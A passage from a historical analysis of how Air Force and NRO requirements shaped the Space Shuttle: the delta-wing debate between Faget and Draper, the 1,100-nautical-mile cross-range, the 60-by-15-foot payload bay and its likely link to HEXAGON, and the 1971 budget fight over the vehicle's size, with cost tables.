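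Other design choices mattered as much or more. In late 1969 Air Force officials said they wanted a conventional aluminium airframe, because industry was short of the machine tools for large titanium parts. Aluminium could withstand only 300 degrees Fahrenheit, compared with 650 for titanium, so it needed more protection from heat. Heppenheimer reports that a complete titanium orbiter, including its heat shield, was expected to weigh some 15 per cent less than an aluminium one. By that estimate, the choice of metal affected the orbiter's weight more than Lockheed's heavier shield did. NASA eventually chose aluminium too, chiefly because titanium structures could cost up to three times as much and were riskier to develop.

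### Faget's wing and Draper's wing

Faget said he habitually took "the most conservative approach". His orbiter would fall through the atmosphere nose-high until it reached about 40,000 feet, where it would be descending at less than 300 feet per second. The pilot would then push the nose down, dive about 15,000 feet to gain speed, level out and land at 130 knots.

Because the vehicle would fly like an airplane only in those last few minutes, Faget could choose the wing for slow flight alone. A straight wing suited slow flight best. It was light, and because it was narrow from front to back, it had little area to protect from heat. A delta wing needed a wide span to land as slowly, and that made it much larger and heavier. A delta-wing orbiter would also have no separate tail to raise the nose, so the pilot would have to use flaps on the back edge of the wing. These added drag at once but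 added lift only after the nose had come up. Faget thought this could make the last seconds before touchdown dangerous.

Alfred Draper, an engineer at the Air Force Flight Dynamics Laboratory in Ohio, began to attack this plan early in 1969. An aircraft with its nose so high is stalled, meaning its wings no longer support it properly. Under Faget's plan, crews would have to dive to recover from a stall on every flight. Air Force pilots regarded stalls and dives as the usual start of a fatal crash. Draper wanted the orbiter to lower its nose and begin to glide while it was still supersonic, so that the pilot would have firm control all the way down.

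That raised a problem of balance. At supersonic speed, a wing's lift effectively acts about midway between its front and back edges. As the aircraft slows below the speed of sound, the lift moves forward and the nose tends to rise. On a straight wing this happens suddenly, near the speed at which drag also changes sharply. On a delta wing the change is more gradual, and small movements of the control surfaces can correct it. The Air Force had already flown large delta-wing aircraft, including the B-58 and XB-70 bombers, at up to three times the speed of sound.

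Draper also argued that a straight wing would turn into a delta if engineers tried to solve the problem properly. They would add small wings near the nose to balance the vehicle, and the lift from these would force them to move the main wings back until they almost met the tail. The natural shape to fill the remaining gap was a triangle. A delta wing was also thick where it met the fuselage, which left room for the landing gear.

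Faget answered the point about balance by saying that "the straight wing never flew at those speeds; it fell at those speeds." If the orbiter did not try to fly until it was well below the speed of sound, the movement of lift would not matter. The dispute was therefore about whether an orbiter should fly or fall through the upper atmosphere. The cross-range requirement settled this without anyone having to show which method was safer. A vehicle that fell could not travel 1,100 nautical miles sideways, so NASA had to accept a vehicle that flew when it accepted that distance at Williamsburg in January 1971.

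Accounts differ on which wing heats up more. NASA's history of the first Shuttle flight cites Draper for the claim that delta-wing vehicles heat up less than straight-wing ones and so need less protection. In the NASA comparison that Heppenheimer reproduces, the delta-wing orbiter has both the higher heating rate and the higher total heat. Both can be true, because heating depends on how the pilot flies as well as on the wing. A broad delta wing spreads the vehicle's weight over more area, so the vehicle can slow down in thinner air and need not get especially hot if it comes in nose-high. If it lowers its nose to glide far, it gets very hot for a long time. Lockheed planned to fly the first test re-entries at the steep nose-up angle that gave the lowest peak temperature and total heat, and later crews would lower the nose step by step to gain range.

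The orbiter that flew combined ideas from both men. It had a delta wing, but it entered the atmosphere with its nose high and its underside forward, then gradually lowered its nose as it descended.

### Would NASA have chosen a delta wing anyway?

Some engineers preferred delta wings for reasons unrelated to cross-range. The clearest case is Lockheed's booster, the huge piloted first stage that was to separate early and return to its base with jet engines. It did not need to glide a thousand miles to the side, but Lockheed still gave it a fixed delta wing. The company accepted that this might make the booster heavier than a straight wing would, because the delta carried less risk of severe heating, particularly where the shock waves from the body and the wing met. Hallion also lists better stability and greater safety in flight among the reasons for rejecting Faget's orbiter.

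Most of the designers working for NASA chose straight wings while they were still free to choose. At the end of 1969, North American Rockwell and McDonnell Douglas had straight-wing orbiters like Faget's, and General Dynamics had one with straight wings that unfolded for landing. Only Lockheed had a triangular orbiter, and according to Heppenheimer the shape appealed partly because it looked like a good way to meet the Air Force's requirement. Faget's office was still drawing straight-wing orbiters in May 1971, four months after Williamsburg. Dale Myers, who ran NASA's crewed programmes, recalled that he finally "denied" the Houston centre any further work on them.

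Without the Air Force, NASA would probably have kept the straight wing for longer, and might have flown it. NASA might also have dropped the wing after closer study of Faget's stall and dive in wind tunnels and by test pilots. The cross-range requirement came before that study, so the record doesn't show which would have happened.

Lockheed's design suggests a third outcome, in which NASA decided on the wing and the heat shield separately. NASA could have chosen a triangular shape for its stability and handling, but given it only enough heat protection for a cross-range of 400 nautical miles. The result would have looked much like the Shuttle but weighed several thousand pounds less. This makes it risky to blame the Air Force for the delta wing and everything that followed from it. The extra thermal protection for the long glide is much easier to trace to the military requirement, since none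 of NASA's own plans called for it.

### Why come back after one orbit?

The 1,100-nautical-mile cross-range requirement makes sense only if a shuttle had to return to Vandenberg after a single orbit. Historians have offered at least five reasons for wanting a single-orbit return, and the evidence for them varies greatly.

Safety is the best-supported reason for the requirement. If an engine or a vital system failed during a launch, the crew might be able to reach orbit but not stay there, and would have to land as soon as possible. After an eastward launch from Florida, an orbiter could circle the Earth once and land at any of several places in the United States. Landing after one orbit was harder if the orbiter had launched from California into a polar orbit. Leroy Day, who led NASA's Shuttle task group, said in a 1983 interview quoted by Heppenheimer that with Faget's straight wing, the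 crew would have had nowhere to land: "You'd be in the water when you came back."

Leroy Day was a senior NASA official, so the Air Force was not alone in this concern. But he exaggerated a little. After a launch due south, the returning track crosses the eastern edge of Alaska about eight minutes before it reaches Vandenberg's latitude. The airfields around Fairbanks would have been about 150 nautical miles to one side, in theory within reach of Faget's orbiter. Landing a damaged spacecraft there in winter was an unattractive plan, and a launch aimed to one side of south would have moved the track. Day himself said that the orbiter needed "quite a few hundred miles" of cross-range to reach land. An emergency landing could justify several hundred nautical miles, but only a rule that the orbiter must return to Vandenberg itself could justify all 1,100.

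Safety also appears as a reason for the cross-range in a memo from 1971. That August, the staff of the National Reconnaissance Office were discussing whether American astronauts should fly over the Soviet Union. They had heard that Shuttle planners intended to avoid it with "dog leg" manoeuvres, turns during the climb to orbit that use extra fuel. Major Harold Coyle looked into the matter and wrote the office's two-page memo, *Manned Space Flights Over the Soviet Union, MOL/STS* (1971). Colonel Ralph Ford had told him that the main reasons for the cross-range were "crew safety and orbit flexibility", and that the option of avoiding Soviet territory was "purely a side benefit".

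Coyle's memo contradicts a website that reproduces it as proof that the Shuttle was given its large wing to stay clear of the Soviet Union. His account is second-hand and dates from seven months after NASA had accepted the requirement. But he was writing for a superior inside the office, under its top-secret security system, so he had no need to hide a secret reason behind a respectable public one. Ford may still have been unaware of some plans or unwilling to discuss them, and "orbit flexibility" is vague enough to cover several kinds of mission.

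One of those would have been an ordinary satellite delivery or retrieval. Hallion describes a flight that leaves Vandenberg, puts a satellite into polar orbit and lands back at the base after one orbit, and he too calls the cross-range for it a "necessary safety concern". NASA's history adds the retrieval of a malfunctioning satellite and gives a different motive, which was that the Shuttle could land before the Soviet Union detected it. This is plausible, since the Air Force's work in space centred on satellites and a short flight left less time for equipment to fail or opponents to interfere. But neither history quotes a planning document for such a flight or explains why a crew with a working orbiter could not wait in orbit until the base came within reach again.

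Heppenheimer gives more attention to getting photographs back quickly. The spy satellites of the 1960s sent their film down in capsules, and it often arrived too late to help in a crisis. Corona photographs of the Six-Day War in June 1967 reached analysts after the fighting had ended. In August 1968 a Corona satellite returned one capsule that showed no Soviet preparations to invade Czechoslovakia. The second capsule clearly showed troops massing, but the Soviets had invaded by the time its film reached Washington. A shuttle might have taken pictures on a single orbit and landed with film less than an hour old.

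The two failures are well documented, but there is little evidence linking them to the Shuttle, and Heppenheimer cites no Air Force plan or officer for the link. The mission would also have had an obvious weakness, because a one-orbit flight passes over the Soviet Union only once. After a launch due south from Vandenberg, that pass always runs near 43 degrees east, slightly east of Moscow, at any time of day. Planners could have shifted it by launching to one side of due south, but each flight would still have covered only one strip, and a shuttle would have had to be ready on the pad when the crisis began. The need soon disappeared because a new satellite, Kennan, began sending its pictures to the ground electronically in December 1976, more than four years before the first Shuttle reached orbit.

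The most dramatic explanation is that the Air Force hoped to steal Soviet satellites. Heppenheimer writes that its planners were "intrigued" by the idea and wanted to do it within one orbit, before the Soviets noticed the loss or could attack the Shuttle. His evidence is thin, because a single footnote covers this story, the derivation of the 1,100 nautical miles and the emergency landings. The footnote lists 1997 conversations with John Pike of the Federation of American Scientists, the interview with Leroy Day, and a thesis by Scott Pace on the Shuttle's design. Heppenheimer's quotation from Day is about emergencies, so the theft story probably came from Pike, an outside analyst speaking about 25 years later, or from Pace.

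NASA's history repeats the idea of a satellite-capture mission without giving a source. The mission would have been extremely difficult. Allowing for the climb and descent, the crew would have had well under an hour to catch a satellite that was not designed for capture, secure it in the payload bay and close the doors. The satellite would also have had to pass near Vandenberg at almost exactly the moment of launch. Some officers may well have discussed the mission, but there is no good evidence that it set the cross-range requirement.

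### The glide in service

No crew ever flew a once-around mission, whether planned or forced by an emergency. The cross-range proved useful in ordinary landings, because it gave crews more passes to choose from when the weather at a landing site was bad or the orbiter's track passed well to one side of the runway. In the 55-degree station orbit that NASA had in mind in 1969, a cross-range of 1,100 nautical miles puts Cape Canaveral within reach on four or five passes a day instead of about one. Crews could not use all of these passes, since some came in the middle of their night and others met the same bad weather.

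Lockheed wrote in 1969 that the first shuttles might not need much cross-range, but that the ability to add it later would be "highly desirable" for versatility. The company proposed giving the shuttle a shape suited to high cross-range from the start and enlarging the heat shield if a mission required it. The requirement that NASA accepted in 1971 instead meant that every orbiter had to carry, from its first flight, the heat protection needed for the long glide.

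## The payload requirement

Histories usually quote the Air Force's three payload figures together: a bay 60 feet long and 15 feet in diameter, and a lift of 40,000 pounds to polar orbit. Each figure had its own origin, and some were more useful to NASA than others. The joint NASA–military committee briefly explained them in a June 1971 report, quoted in The Space Review. The weight allowed for better versions of existing satellites and for growth in the 1980s. The length was for "current and projected missions", and the diameter was for "high energy missions", which carried a satellite and a rocket stage to push it far above the Shuttle's own orbit.

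### Why 40,000 pounds became 65,000

Heppenheimer recounts that at their briefing on 29 June 1970, Air Force officers looked eight to ten years ahead and reviewed how their rockets had grown. The heaviest satellite then under construction, HEXAGON, weighed 30,000 pounds, so a capacity of 40,000 pounds left room for a successor a third heavier. Forty thousand pounds was also slightly more than any planned Titan could lift. The Titan III-C was rated at 23,000 pounds, and the projected Titan III-M would have lifted no more than 38,000.

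The gap between 40,000 pounds to polar orbit and the equivalent 65,000 pounds due east from Florida comes from the Earth's rotation. The ground at Cape Canaveral moves east at about 1,340 feet per second, and a rocket standing on it has that speed before it lifts off. A low orbit requires about 25,570 feet per second, so on an eastward launch the rocket has to add only 24,230. At Vandenberg the ground moves east at about 1,250 feet per second. A polar orbit has no eastward motion, so the rocket has to cancel that speed while it builds up its full speed to the south. The two motions are at right angles, which makes the total

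√(25,570² + 1,250²) ≈ 25,600 feet per second

The polar launch therefore needs about 1,370 feet per second more than the eastward one. Burning hydrogen and oxygen produces an exhaust speed of about 14,500 feet per second, and the standard rocket equation gives the effect on the mass that reaches orbit:

polar mass ÷ eastward mass = e^(−1,370/14,500) ≈ 0.91

The vehicle loses 9 per cent of the total weight it could have taken to orbit. The orbiter cannot get any lighter, so the whole loss comes out of the payload. Lockheed's 184,000-pound orbiter of 1969 would have weighed 249,000 pounds with 65,000 pounds of cargo. Nine per cent of that is about 22,500 pounds, close to the 25,000-pound difference between NASA's two figures. The real loss would be somewhat larger, because tanks of a fixed size cannot hold extra propellant in place of the missing cargo.

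NASA's 55-degree station orbit lies between these extremes. A launch into it from Florida keeps about two-thirds of the advantage of launching due east, so a vehicle that met the Air Force's requirement could have carried roughly 56,000 pounds there at the same low altitude. In 1970, NASA told its contractors to plan for only 25,000 pounds to the station. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the station would have flown higher and the orbiter was then supposed to carry jet engines for landing. Even so, the Air Force wanted much more capacity than NASA was planning at the time.

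The Air Force was asking for only a little more than NASA's engineers had considered a little earlier. One early NASA study assumed 50,000-pound payloads, 15 feet by 60 feet, to the same 55-degree orbit. A second study for NASA also started from 50,000 pounds and found that a large payload appeared to add little to development cost. Its engineers recommended a big vehicle as a precaution, because the design was acutely sensitive to changes in the requirements. NASA already had its own reasons for a heavy-lift shuttle, though it had set them aside by the time the Air Force made its demand.

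The polar figure later changed. In its June 1971 report, the committee asked for 40,000 to 53,000 pounds and then for 40,000 to 50,000, specifying polar orbit both times, apparently by mistake. NASA kept 65,000 pounds as the Shuttle's stated capacity, a figure repeated in American Spacecraft's *Space Shuttle Vehicle*. But the final design carried its external tank almost all the way to orbit, so the polar penalty applied to the tank's weight too. By the same arithmetic, a Shuttle that could lift exactly 65,000 pounds eastward would have lifted somewhat less than 40,000 from Vandenberg.

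In 1973, NASA's Houston centre added a requirement for the weight the shuttle had to carry back to Earth. The Space Review's *Black ops and the shuttle (part 1)* describes two reference missions, 3A and 3B. In 3A, an orbiter would take a large payload to polar orbit and return to Vandenberg. In 3B, it would quickly find and retrieve the same payload, then land with 25,000 pounds in the bay. The article connects this weight with a declassified figure for HEXAGON satellites. But about half of a HEXAGON's launch weight was fuel, film and film-return capsules, so a used one would have weighed only about 15,000 pounds. HEXAGON's managers also did not want the satellites back. Raymond Anderson, who ran the programme, wrote in April 1975 that once he had a good satellite in orbit, "I sure don't want to bring it back" for contractors to take apart and rebuild.

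### The puzzle of the 60-foot length

Heppenheimer attributes the length of the payload bay to the length of photographic satellites, which are telescopes. Corona, with its attached rocket stage, had grown from 19 feet to 26. He gives the size of HEXAGON, popularly known as Big Bird, as 40 feet by 10, and says its successor, Kennan, would reach 64 feet. He says Air Force planners asked for a 60-foot bay because they saw satellites getting longer.

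Heppenheimer gave the wrong dimensions for HEXAGON, which was still secret when he wrote in 1999. The NRO declassified the satellite on 17 September 2011 and put one on display. SatNews (2011) reported that it was 60 feet long.

When Air Force officers briefed the committee, the 60-foot HEXAGON satellite was one year from its first launch. If HEXAGON had been 40 feet long, no known satellite of 1970 would have needed a 60-foot bay, and the requirement would have depended on Kennan. Heppenheimer concedes that Kennan's size had not yet been decided. His figure of 64 feet would have made it too long for the bay, but that figure may also be wrong, since The Space Review has published a drawing of a Kennan inside the bay.

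Dwayne Day, who has written more about this question than anyone else, has changed his mind about whether HEXAGON set the size of the bay. In 2006 he doubted that it had, because the satellite was narrow enough for a Titan III and did not need a bay 15 feet wide. That was a good argument about the width, but it did not address the length. *The HEXAGON and the Space Shuttle*, which Day wrote just after HEXAGON was declassified, called the length "a mystery". With a mapping camera attached to its front, HEXAGON was within a few inches of 60 feet long, which left almost no clearance at either end of the bay. Day thought that it probably would not have fitted unless technicians removed the camera.

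By 2017 he was writing that the need to carry HEXAGON had "dictated" the length. In *The NRO and the Space Shuttle* (The Space Review, 2022), he said this had "long been clear". By then he had new sources, including parts of an official history by Vance Mitchell, but he used them mainly for the years after 1972 and cited none for the length. His later view may well be right, but he has not published the evidence that changed his mind.

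The tight fit is a weaker objection than it first appears, because the mapping camera flew only from the fifth mission onwards and the satellite could do its main job without it. HEXAGON's builders also seem to have considered the bay a manageable problem. In January 1972, Lockheed and the camera maker Perkin-Elmer finished a study of the smallest changes that would let the satellite fly on the Shuttle. The simplest version needed internal strengthening and new mounting points, because the Shuttle would hold the satellite along its sides, whereas a Titan supported it from its base. In 1973 the contractors drew a more ambitious version with a shorter, wider rear section, which freed enough length at the front for six film capsules instead of four.

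The other explanations are less convincing. Yarymovych said he used the Manned Orbiting Laboratory, which was only 41 feet long, as the baseline for the military's requirements. Upper stages are a better candidate, since a satellite and its upper stage together could easily fill 60 feet. The committee's phrase "current and projected missions" suggests that the planners had more than one payload in mind. HEXAGON is the only known satellite that fits the word "current", so it probably set the minimum length. Upper stages and future satellites gave the Air Force more reasons not to accept anything shorter.

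### The 15-foot diameter

HEXAGON was only 10 feet across, because it had to fit on a Titan. The better-documented explanation for the wider bay is that the Air Force needed it to fit an upper stage. Day writes that the NRO wanted to send large intelligence satellites to geosynchronous orbit, about 22,000 miles up, where a satellite keeps pace with the turning Earth. The Shuttle could not go nearly that high, so each satellite would have needed a powerful stage that burned liquid hydrogen. Some writers have guessed instead that the Air Force wanted the width for the large mirrors of future photographic satellites.

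Liquid hydrogen weighs only about 4.4 pounds per cubic foot, against 62 for water, so it needs big tanks. The volume of a cylinder grows with the square of its diameter, so a small increase in width saves a lot of length. Suppose a stage takes up 25 feet of a bay 60 feet long and 15 feet wide, leaving 35 feet for the satellite. In a bay 12 feet wide, the same volume would take up 39 feet and leave 21. This is why the committee wrote that missions to high orbits needed a width of 15 feet "if the 60 foot length is not to be exceeded".

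NASA wanted the width for similar reasons. In July 1969, about six months before Paine wrote to Seamans about the bay, NASA (1969) published a summary of its needs. It expected satellites and modules about 15 feet across that would be light for their size. It also hoped to launch a fueled Centaur, an existing hydrogen-burning stage, with a 10,000-pound payload on a single flight. A 20,000-pound probe to Venus or Mars would need a second flight to fuel the Centaur in orbit. Later plans included a space tug, a reusable stage that would move satellites between orbits. In a paper written after early 1971, NASA objected to one alternative design because it could not hold a tug and a payload together. That design would therefore have been poor at bringing anything back from the high orbits where most practical satellites worked.

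According to Heppenheimer, NASA wanted the bay to be 15 feet wide mainly so that it could carry space station modules 14 feet across. The dates do not quite support this. When Paine gave the bay's dimensions as 15 by 60 feet in January 1970, NASA's contractors were designing a station 33 feet across that would be launched in one piece on a Saturn V. NASA shifted its attention to modules only in the second half of that year. Some planners may have been thinking about modules earlier, but it is at least as likely that the modules were sized to fit the bay.

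| Bay (diameter by length, feet) | Volume (cubic feet) | Where it came up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 22 by 30 | 11,400 | Alternative in NASA's studies before 1970 |
| 15 by 60 | 10,600 | Paine's letter of January 1970, and the final design |
| 12 by 60 | 6,800 | Faget's proposal, late 1970 |
| 12 by 40 | 4,500 | Myers's question to Hansen, June 1971 |

The Air Force had more influence on the shape of the payload bay than on its volume. NASA had studied a short, wide bay with slightly more volume than the one it built, but that bay could not have held a 60-foot satellite.

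In the memo that drew Major Crotty's refusal, Faget proposed narrowing the bay to 12 feet. He remarked that the Air Force seemed less firm about the diameter than about the length, and added, "NASA has no need for 15 ft. diameter either." Heppenheimer's account of this episode draws on Pace's *Engineering design and political choice* (1982), an MIT master's thesis.

Faget was right that no NASA payload under construction needed 15 feet, though he was contradicting NASA's own 1969 list and the plans for the tug. The government had approved neither a tug nor a station. NASA wanted the wide bay for its station, but a station did not strictly require it. In July 1971 engineers at North American Rockwell began to examine how a smaller bay would affect their modular station. Jones, Williams and Wiley (1972), in *Modular Space Station Phase B Extension Preliminary System Design*, compared the standard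 modules, 14 feet by 60, with modules of 12 by 60, 14 by 40 and 12 by 40, and drew up designs for all three smaller sizes.

### Hansen's letter

The Air Force defended the payload bay's length hardest. In June 1971, Myers asked Hansen about a smaller bay, 12 feet by 40. In his letter of 21 June, Hansen called length "the more critical dimension" and gave figures from two forecasts of military payloads for the 1980s, which he called Option B and Option C.

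| Forecast | Military payloads | Still needing a Titan III if the bay were 40 feet long | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Option C | 149 | 71 | 48% |
| Option B | 232 | 129 | 56% |

Hansen based the 60-foot requirement on satellites already in use, the possible need for a reusable upper stage, and limited growth. His warning that the military would keep some Titans was serious because keeping them meant paying for their factory, launch pads and crews, however rarely the rockets flew. NASA nevertheless continued to consider smaller bays later in 1971, when its budget tightened.

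HEXAGON can explain only a small part of Hansen's numbers. Its contractors assumed two missions a year in their 1973 study, or about 20 in a decade. Even in the smaller forecast, about 50 of the 71 long payloads must have been something other than HEXAGON, either future satellites or shorter ones with upper stages attached. In the passage that Heppenheimer quotes, Hansen does not separate the two. The forecasts differed most in their number of long payloads. Option B had 83 more payloads than Option C, and 58 of the extra ones were too long for a 40-foot bay. A planner who doubted the more distant projects could therefore have weakened the case for a 60-foot bay considerably without removing any satellite then in service from the forecast.

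### Did the forecast satellites exist?

Hans Mark, who became director of the NRO in August 1977, later wrote that he had urged spacecraft designers to make full use of the Shuttle's capacity. He was "partially successful", and some spacecraft came to use its full lift and volume. He found it interesting that NASA had designed the Shuttle for such spacecraft seven years earlier. To Day, Mark's account raised the troubling possibility that no large satellites were under way in 1977, since Mark had to ask for them, and that NASA had designed the orbiter around a need that did not exist until Mark created it.

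Day allowed for other readings of Mark's remark, and one of them now has more support. In January 1977 the NRO's deputy director, Charles Cook, ruled that no satellite should depend on the Shuttle until it had proved reliable. Designers who had to keep their satellites compatible with a Titan could not make them wide enough to fill the Shuttle's 15-foot bay. The lack of satellites that wide in 1977 is therefore weak evidence that the planners of 1970 had invented them.

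At least one large satellite did follow. By early 1978 the NRO had chosen to design a CIA satellite for the Shuttle alone. It intercepted radio signals, and its big antennas fit more easily into the Shuttle's wide bay than on top of a Titan. Mark said in 1997 that squeezing such satellites into existing rockets would have compromised what they could do. HEXAGON never flew on the Shuttle, because the NRO planned to retire it at about the time the Vandenberg launch site would be ready.

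The forecast numbers are harder to defend. According to a 1978 transition plan, the NRO was then operating eight satellite systems and had only one new system at the proposal stage, though other sources suggest two. Many details remain secret, but nothing now public comes close to the 71 long payloads in Hansen's smaller forecast. In 1970 the Air Force had a real reason to want a long bay, but much less reason to expect to fill it seven times a year.

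### McLucas's account and the civilian payloads

McLucas, the NRO's director at the time, claimed that the military decided the size of the payload bay. "In effect we determined the ultimate size of the shuttle", he wrote in his memoirs, which The Space Review quotes. He says that he and John Foster of the Pentagon's research office agreed that the Shuttle would be worth using only if it could carry their largest payloads. By his account, NASA had been planning a bay of about 40 feet by 12, but he and Foster considered future satellites and told NASA that it had to be 60 feet by 15.

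McLucas's recollection fits the Air Force's firmness about the length, but not NASA's early studies, which used bays of 15 by 60 or 22 by 30 feet. The smaller size he remembered is the one Myers raised in June 1971. McLucas may have mistaken this late proposal to shrink the bay for NASA's original plan. It is also possible that the 60-foot figure in NASA's studies originally came from the military, through the joint study of 1969.

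McLucas also conceded that NASA might have been better off in some respects with a somewhat smaller Shuttle "that would not put so much stress on its engines". A shorter bay allows a shorter, lighter orbiter, which needs less thrust to reach orbit. But he noted that such a vehicle could not have carried large civilian payloads such as the Chandra X-ray telescope, which the Shuttle launched in 1999. Chandra was 43 feet long, three feet too long for the smaller bay.

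Chandra's designers knew the bay's size, however, and if it had been 40 feet long they might have built a shorter telescope or chosen another rocket. The Hubble Space Telescope, about 43 feet long and 14 feet across, made similar use of the bay in 1990. So did the American, European and Japanese modules of the International Space Station. They were roughly 14 feet across, the width North American Rockwell's engineers had drawn for their station in 1971.

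## Budget cuts, the final design and its cost

In May 1971, four months after NASA had accepted the military's requirements at Williamsburg, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) proposed capping NASA's spending at $3.2 billion a year for five years. George Low, NASA's deputy administrator, responded with a plan to spend at most $1 billion a year on the Shuttle. The vehicle NASA's contractors were then designing would have needed more than twice that in its most expensive year.

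To save money, OMB's staff asked for a smaller vehicle. In July they told NASA to describe an orbiter with "minimum performance characteristics", including a short cross-range and a smaller, lighter payload. Donald Rice, the OMB assistant director responsible for NASA, complained four years later that he could hardly get the agency to consider less demanding missions. NASA kept the payload bay, lift capacity and cross-range, so it had to save money by throwing away parts of the vehicle it had meant to reuse.

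### From a flyback booster to an outside tank

In early 1971 the planned Shuttle consisted of two piloted, winged vehicles. A booster somewhat larger than a Boeing 747 would accelerate the orbiter to about 10,000 feet per second, release it and fly home on jet engines. The orbiter would carry all its propellant inside its body, so empty tanks would make up much of what had to survive re-entry.

Grumman, an aircraft company that NASA had hired to study alternatives, found a way to shrink both the orbiter and the booster. Liquid hydrogen made up about a seventh of the propellant by weight but nearly three-quarters by volume. If the orbiter carried its hydrogen in cheap outside tanks and dropped them before re-entry, it could be much smaller, with less surface to protect from heat. The tanks could also hold extra hydrogen for little added weight, so the orbiter could supply more of the speed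 needed to reach orbit and the booster could release it at 7,000 feet per second. A slower booster needed less propellant and almost no thermal protection, because its metal structure could absorb the brief heat of its return. Heppenheimer reports that the combined empty weight of the two vehicles fell from 1.02 million pounds to 692,000. Grumman also expected each flight to cost slightly less, because the savings on propellant and refurbishment would exceed the $740,000 added by the tanks.

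In May 1971 Max Faget drew designs that moved the liquid oxygen outside as well, into a single large tank under the orbiter's belly. By September the main contractors had accepted this layout. It had advantages besides cost. Hydrogen leaking from an outside tank would blow away instead of collecting inside the orbiter, and if the vehicle gained weight during development, NASA could lengthen the tank without redesigning the orbiter.

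The booster now had so much less to do that simpler designs became possible. NASA first favoured either a winged version of the Saturn V's first stage or a "pressure-fed" rocket, which used gas pressure instead of pumps to push propellant into its engines. Late in October, Heiss and Morgenstern wrote directly to James Fletcher, NASA's Administrator since May, to recommend a cheaper layout, the one that eventually flew, with an unpiloted booster on each side of the tank. They left open whether the boosters would use liquid or solid fuel. The table gives two contractors' estimates for each step, with development costs in billions of dollars and flight costs in millions.

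| Design | Grumman: development | Grumman: per flight | McDonnell Douglas: development | McDonnell Douglas: per flight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fully reusable, two stages | 7.8 | 4.3 | 9.8 | – |
| Hydrogen in outside tanks | 6.5 | 4.2 | 8.7 | – |
| All propellant outside, two liquid boosters | 4.0 | 8.2 | 4.8 | 6.4 |
| All propellant outside, two solid boosters | – | – | 4.3 | 9.9 |

In Grumman's estimates, spending in the most expensive year fell from $2.2 billion to $0.97 billion, just under Low's limit, while the cost of a flight almost doubled. The figures were rough, and the two companies differed by $2 billion on the fully reusable design alone.

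OMB's staff distrusted NASA's cost estimate because NASA had halved it in six months while giving up almost none of the Shuttle's capability. In October a White House panel under Alexander Flax, who ran a Pentagon research institute, warned that development might cost 30 to 50 per cent more than NASA said. But the budget limit also pushed NASA away from a vehicle that it might never have finished. Charles Donlan, who directed the Shuttle programme in Washington, recalled in 1983 that studying the fully reusable design closely had convinced his staff that nobody would build it "in this century". "Thank God for all the pressures," he added. Donlan was defending the design that had replaced it, but nobody did build a fully reusable shuttle before the century ended.

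### The Pentagon's second thoughts

On 19 October 1971 Fletcher had lunch with David Packard, the Deputy Secretary of Defense. The next day he described the conversation in a memo to Low, which Heppenheimer quotes. Packard was uneasy about the military's requirements. He thought the cross-range requirement might be "artificial" and said the Pentagon could easily change it if it was causing difficulties. The two men agreed that the payload weight was "somewhat arbitrary". Fletcher told Packard that the bay's diameter came mainly from NASA and its length probably from the Air Force. Packard knew which programme had set the length. Fletcher could not name it in the memo, but both men thought something could be done about the length too.

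The memo is good evidence that the requirement for a 60-foot bay came from a single secret programme, most likely HEXAGON. It also suggests that the Pentagon's leaders were more flexible about the requirements than Hansen's June letter had implied. However, Packard admitted that he did not fully understand the cross-range requirement, and he left office that December. Fletcher never found out whether the Air Force and the NRO would have gone along with Packard. He said nothing of this to OMB, because he wanted to keep a smaller bay in reserve as a concession for their coming negotiations.

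By then NASA had found its own reasons to keep the cross-range. When OMB's pressure reopened the question of a straight wing in December, Donlan ruled it out. He told Low that high cross-range was "fundamental to the operation of the orbiter" because it gave crews more ways to abort a flight safely and more chances to land at Cape Canaveral. He also expected a delta wing to fly more steadily and its heating to be easier to predict. His view shows that the Air Force was no longer the only obstacle to a simpler orbiter, but not what NASA's engineers would have chosen in 1970, before they spent most of a year on delta-wing designs.

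### Five sizes of Shuttle

On 2 December 1971 OMB recommended a smaller Shuttle to Nixon, with a bay of 10 by 30 feet, a payload of 30,000 pounds and a cost of $4 billion to $5 billion. By OMB's count it could still carry about 80 per cent of the payloads NASA planned for the bigger one. The Titan III would launch the few that did not fit, including large intelligence satellites. OMB argued in its memo that the country might not want "all our eggs in one basket" for national security. Nixon agreed about a week later.

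Fletcher refused to accept this Shuttle. On 29 December he sent Caspar Weinberger, OMB's deputy director, a comparison of five sizes. He still called the full-size vehicle the "best buy", but offered to settle for a bay of 14 by 45 feet.

| Bay (feet) | Lift (pounds) | Development ($ billions) | Per flight ($ millions) | Per pound ($) | Who argued for it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 by 30 | 30,000 | 4.7 | 6.6 | 220 | OMB, early December |
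| 12 by 40 | 30,000 | 4.9 | 7.0 | 233 | Rice's staff, late December, as the least bad shuttle |
| 14 by 45 | 45,000 | 5.0 | 7.5 | 167 | Fletcher, as a compromise |
| 14 by 50 | 65,000 | 5.2 | 7.6 | 117 | Nobody; NASA studied it for comparison |
| 15 by 60 | 65,000 | 5.5 | 7.7 | 118 | NASA's first choice, then George Shultz |

The full-size Shuttle would cost $0.8 billion more to develop than OMB's and $1.1 million more per flight, an increase of 17 per cent in both. Its payload bay would have four and a half times the volume, and it could lift more than twice the weight. Military requirements accounted for only part of the extra cost. Fletcher told OMB that a Shuttle lifting only 30,000 pounds could not carry space station modules or supply a station, and he called a 14 by 45 foot bay and 45,000 pounds of lift the minimum that NASA could accept. Going from that minimum to the full size added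 $0.5 billion to development and $0.2 million to each flight, or 9 per cent of the development cost and less than 3 per cent of the cost of a flight. These figures are the closest available estimate of what the military's size requirement cost, but they are slightly too high, because the larger bay would also let the Shuttle carry some planetary probes, and a space tug together with its payload.

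Some of NASA's weight estimates also suggest this. Williamson's *Developing the Space Shuttle* reprints a list of the designs that the Houston centre studied between 1969 and 1971. One delta-wing orbiter with a full-size bay had a landing weight of 135,000 pounds. Shortening its bay to 40 feet saved 7,000 pounds, and a similar design with a bay of 12 by 40 feet saved 10,000. All three were to carry the same payload weight. A long bay is mostly empty space with a thin wall around it, so extra length added little to the orbiter's weight as long as the payload weight stayed the same.

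NASA's table is still somewhat suspect because the agency prepared it to win an argument. William Lilly, NASA's chief budget officer, later said that his office did studies to prove that OMB's staff were biased and wrong. NASA had also ruled out the straight wing before it made the comparison, so the table probably leaves out the cost of the cross-range. The estimates were also unstable. By March NASA had raised its figure for the full-size orbiter alone by about $600 million, more than the difference in cost between Fletcher's compromise and the Shuttle he wanted.

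### Why the full size won

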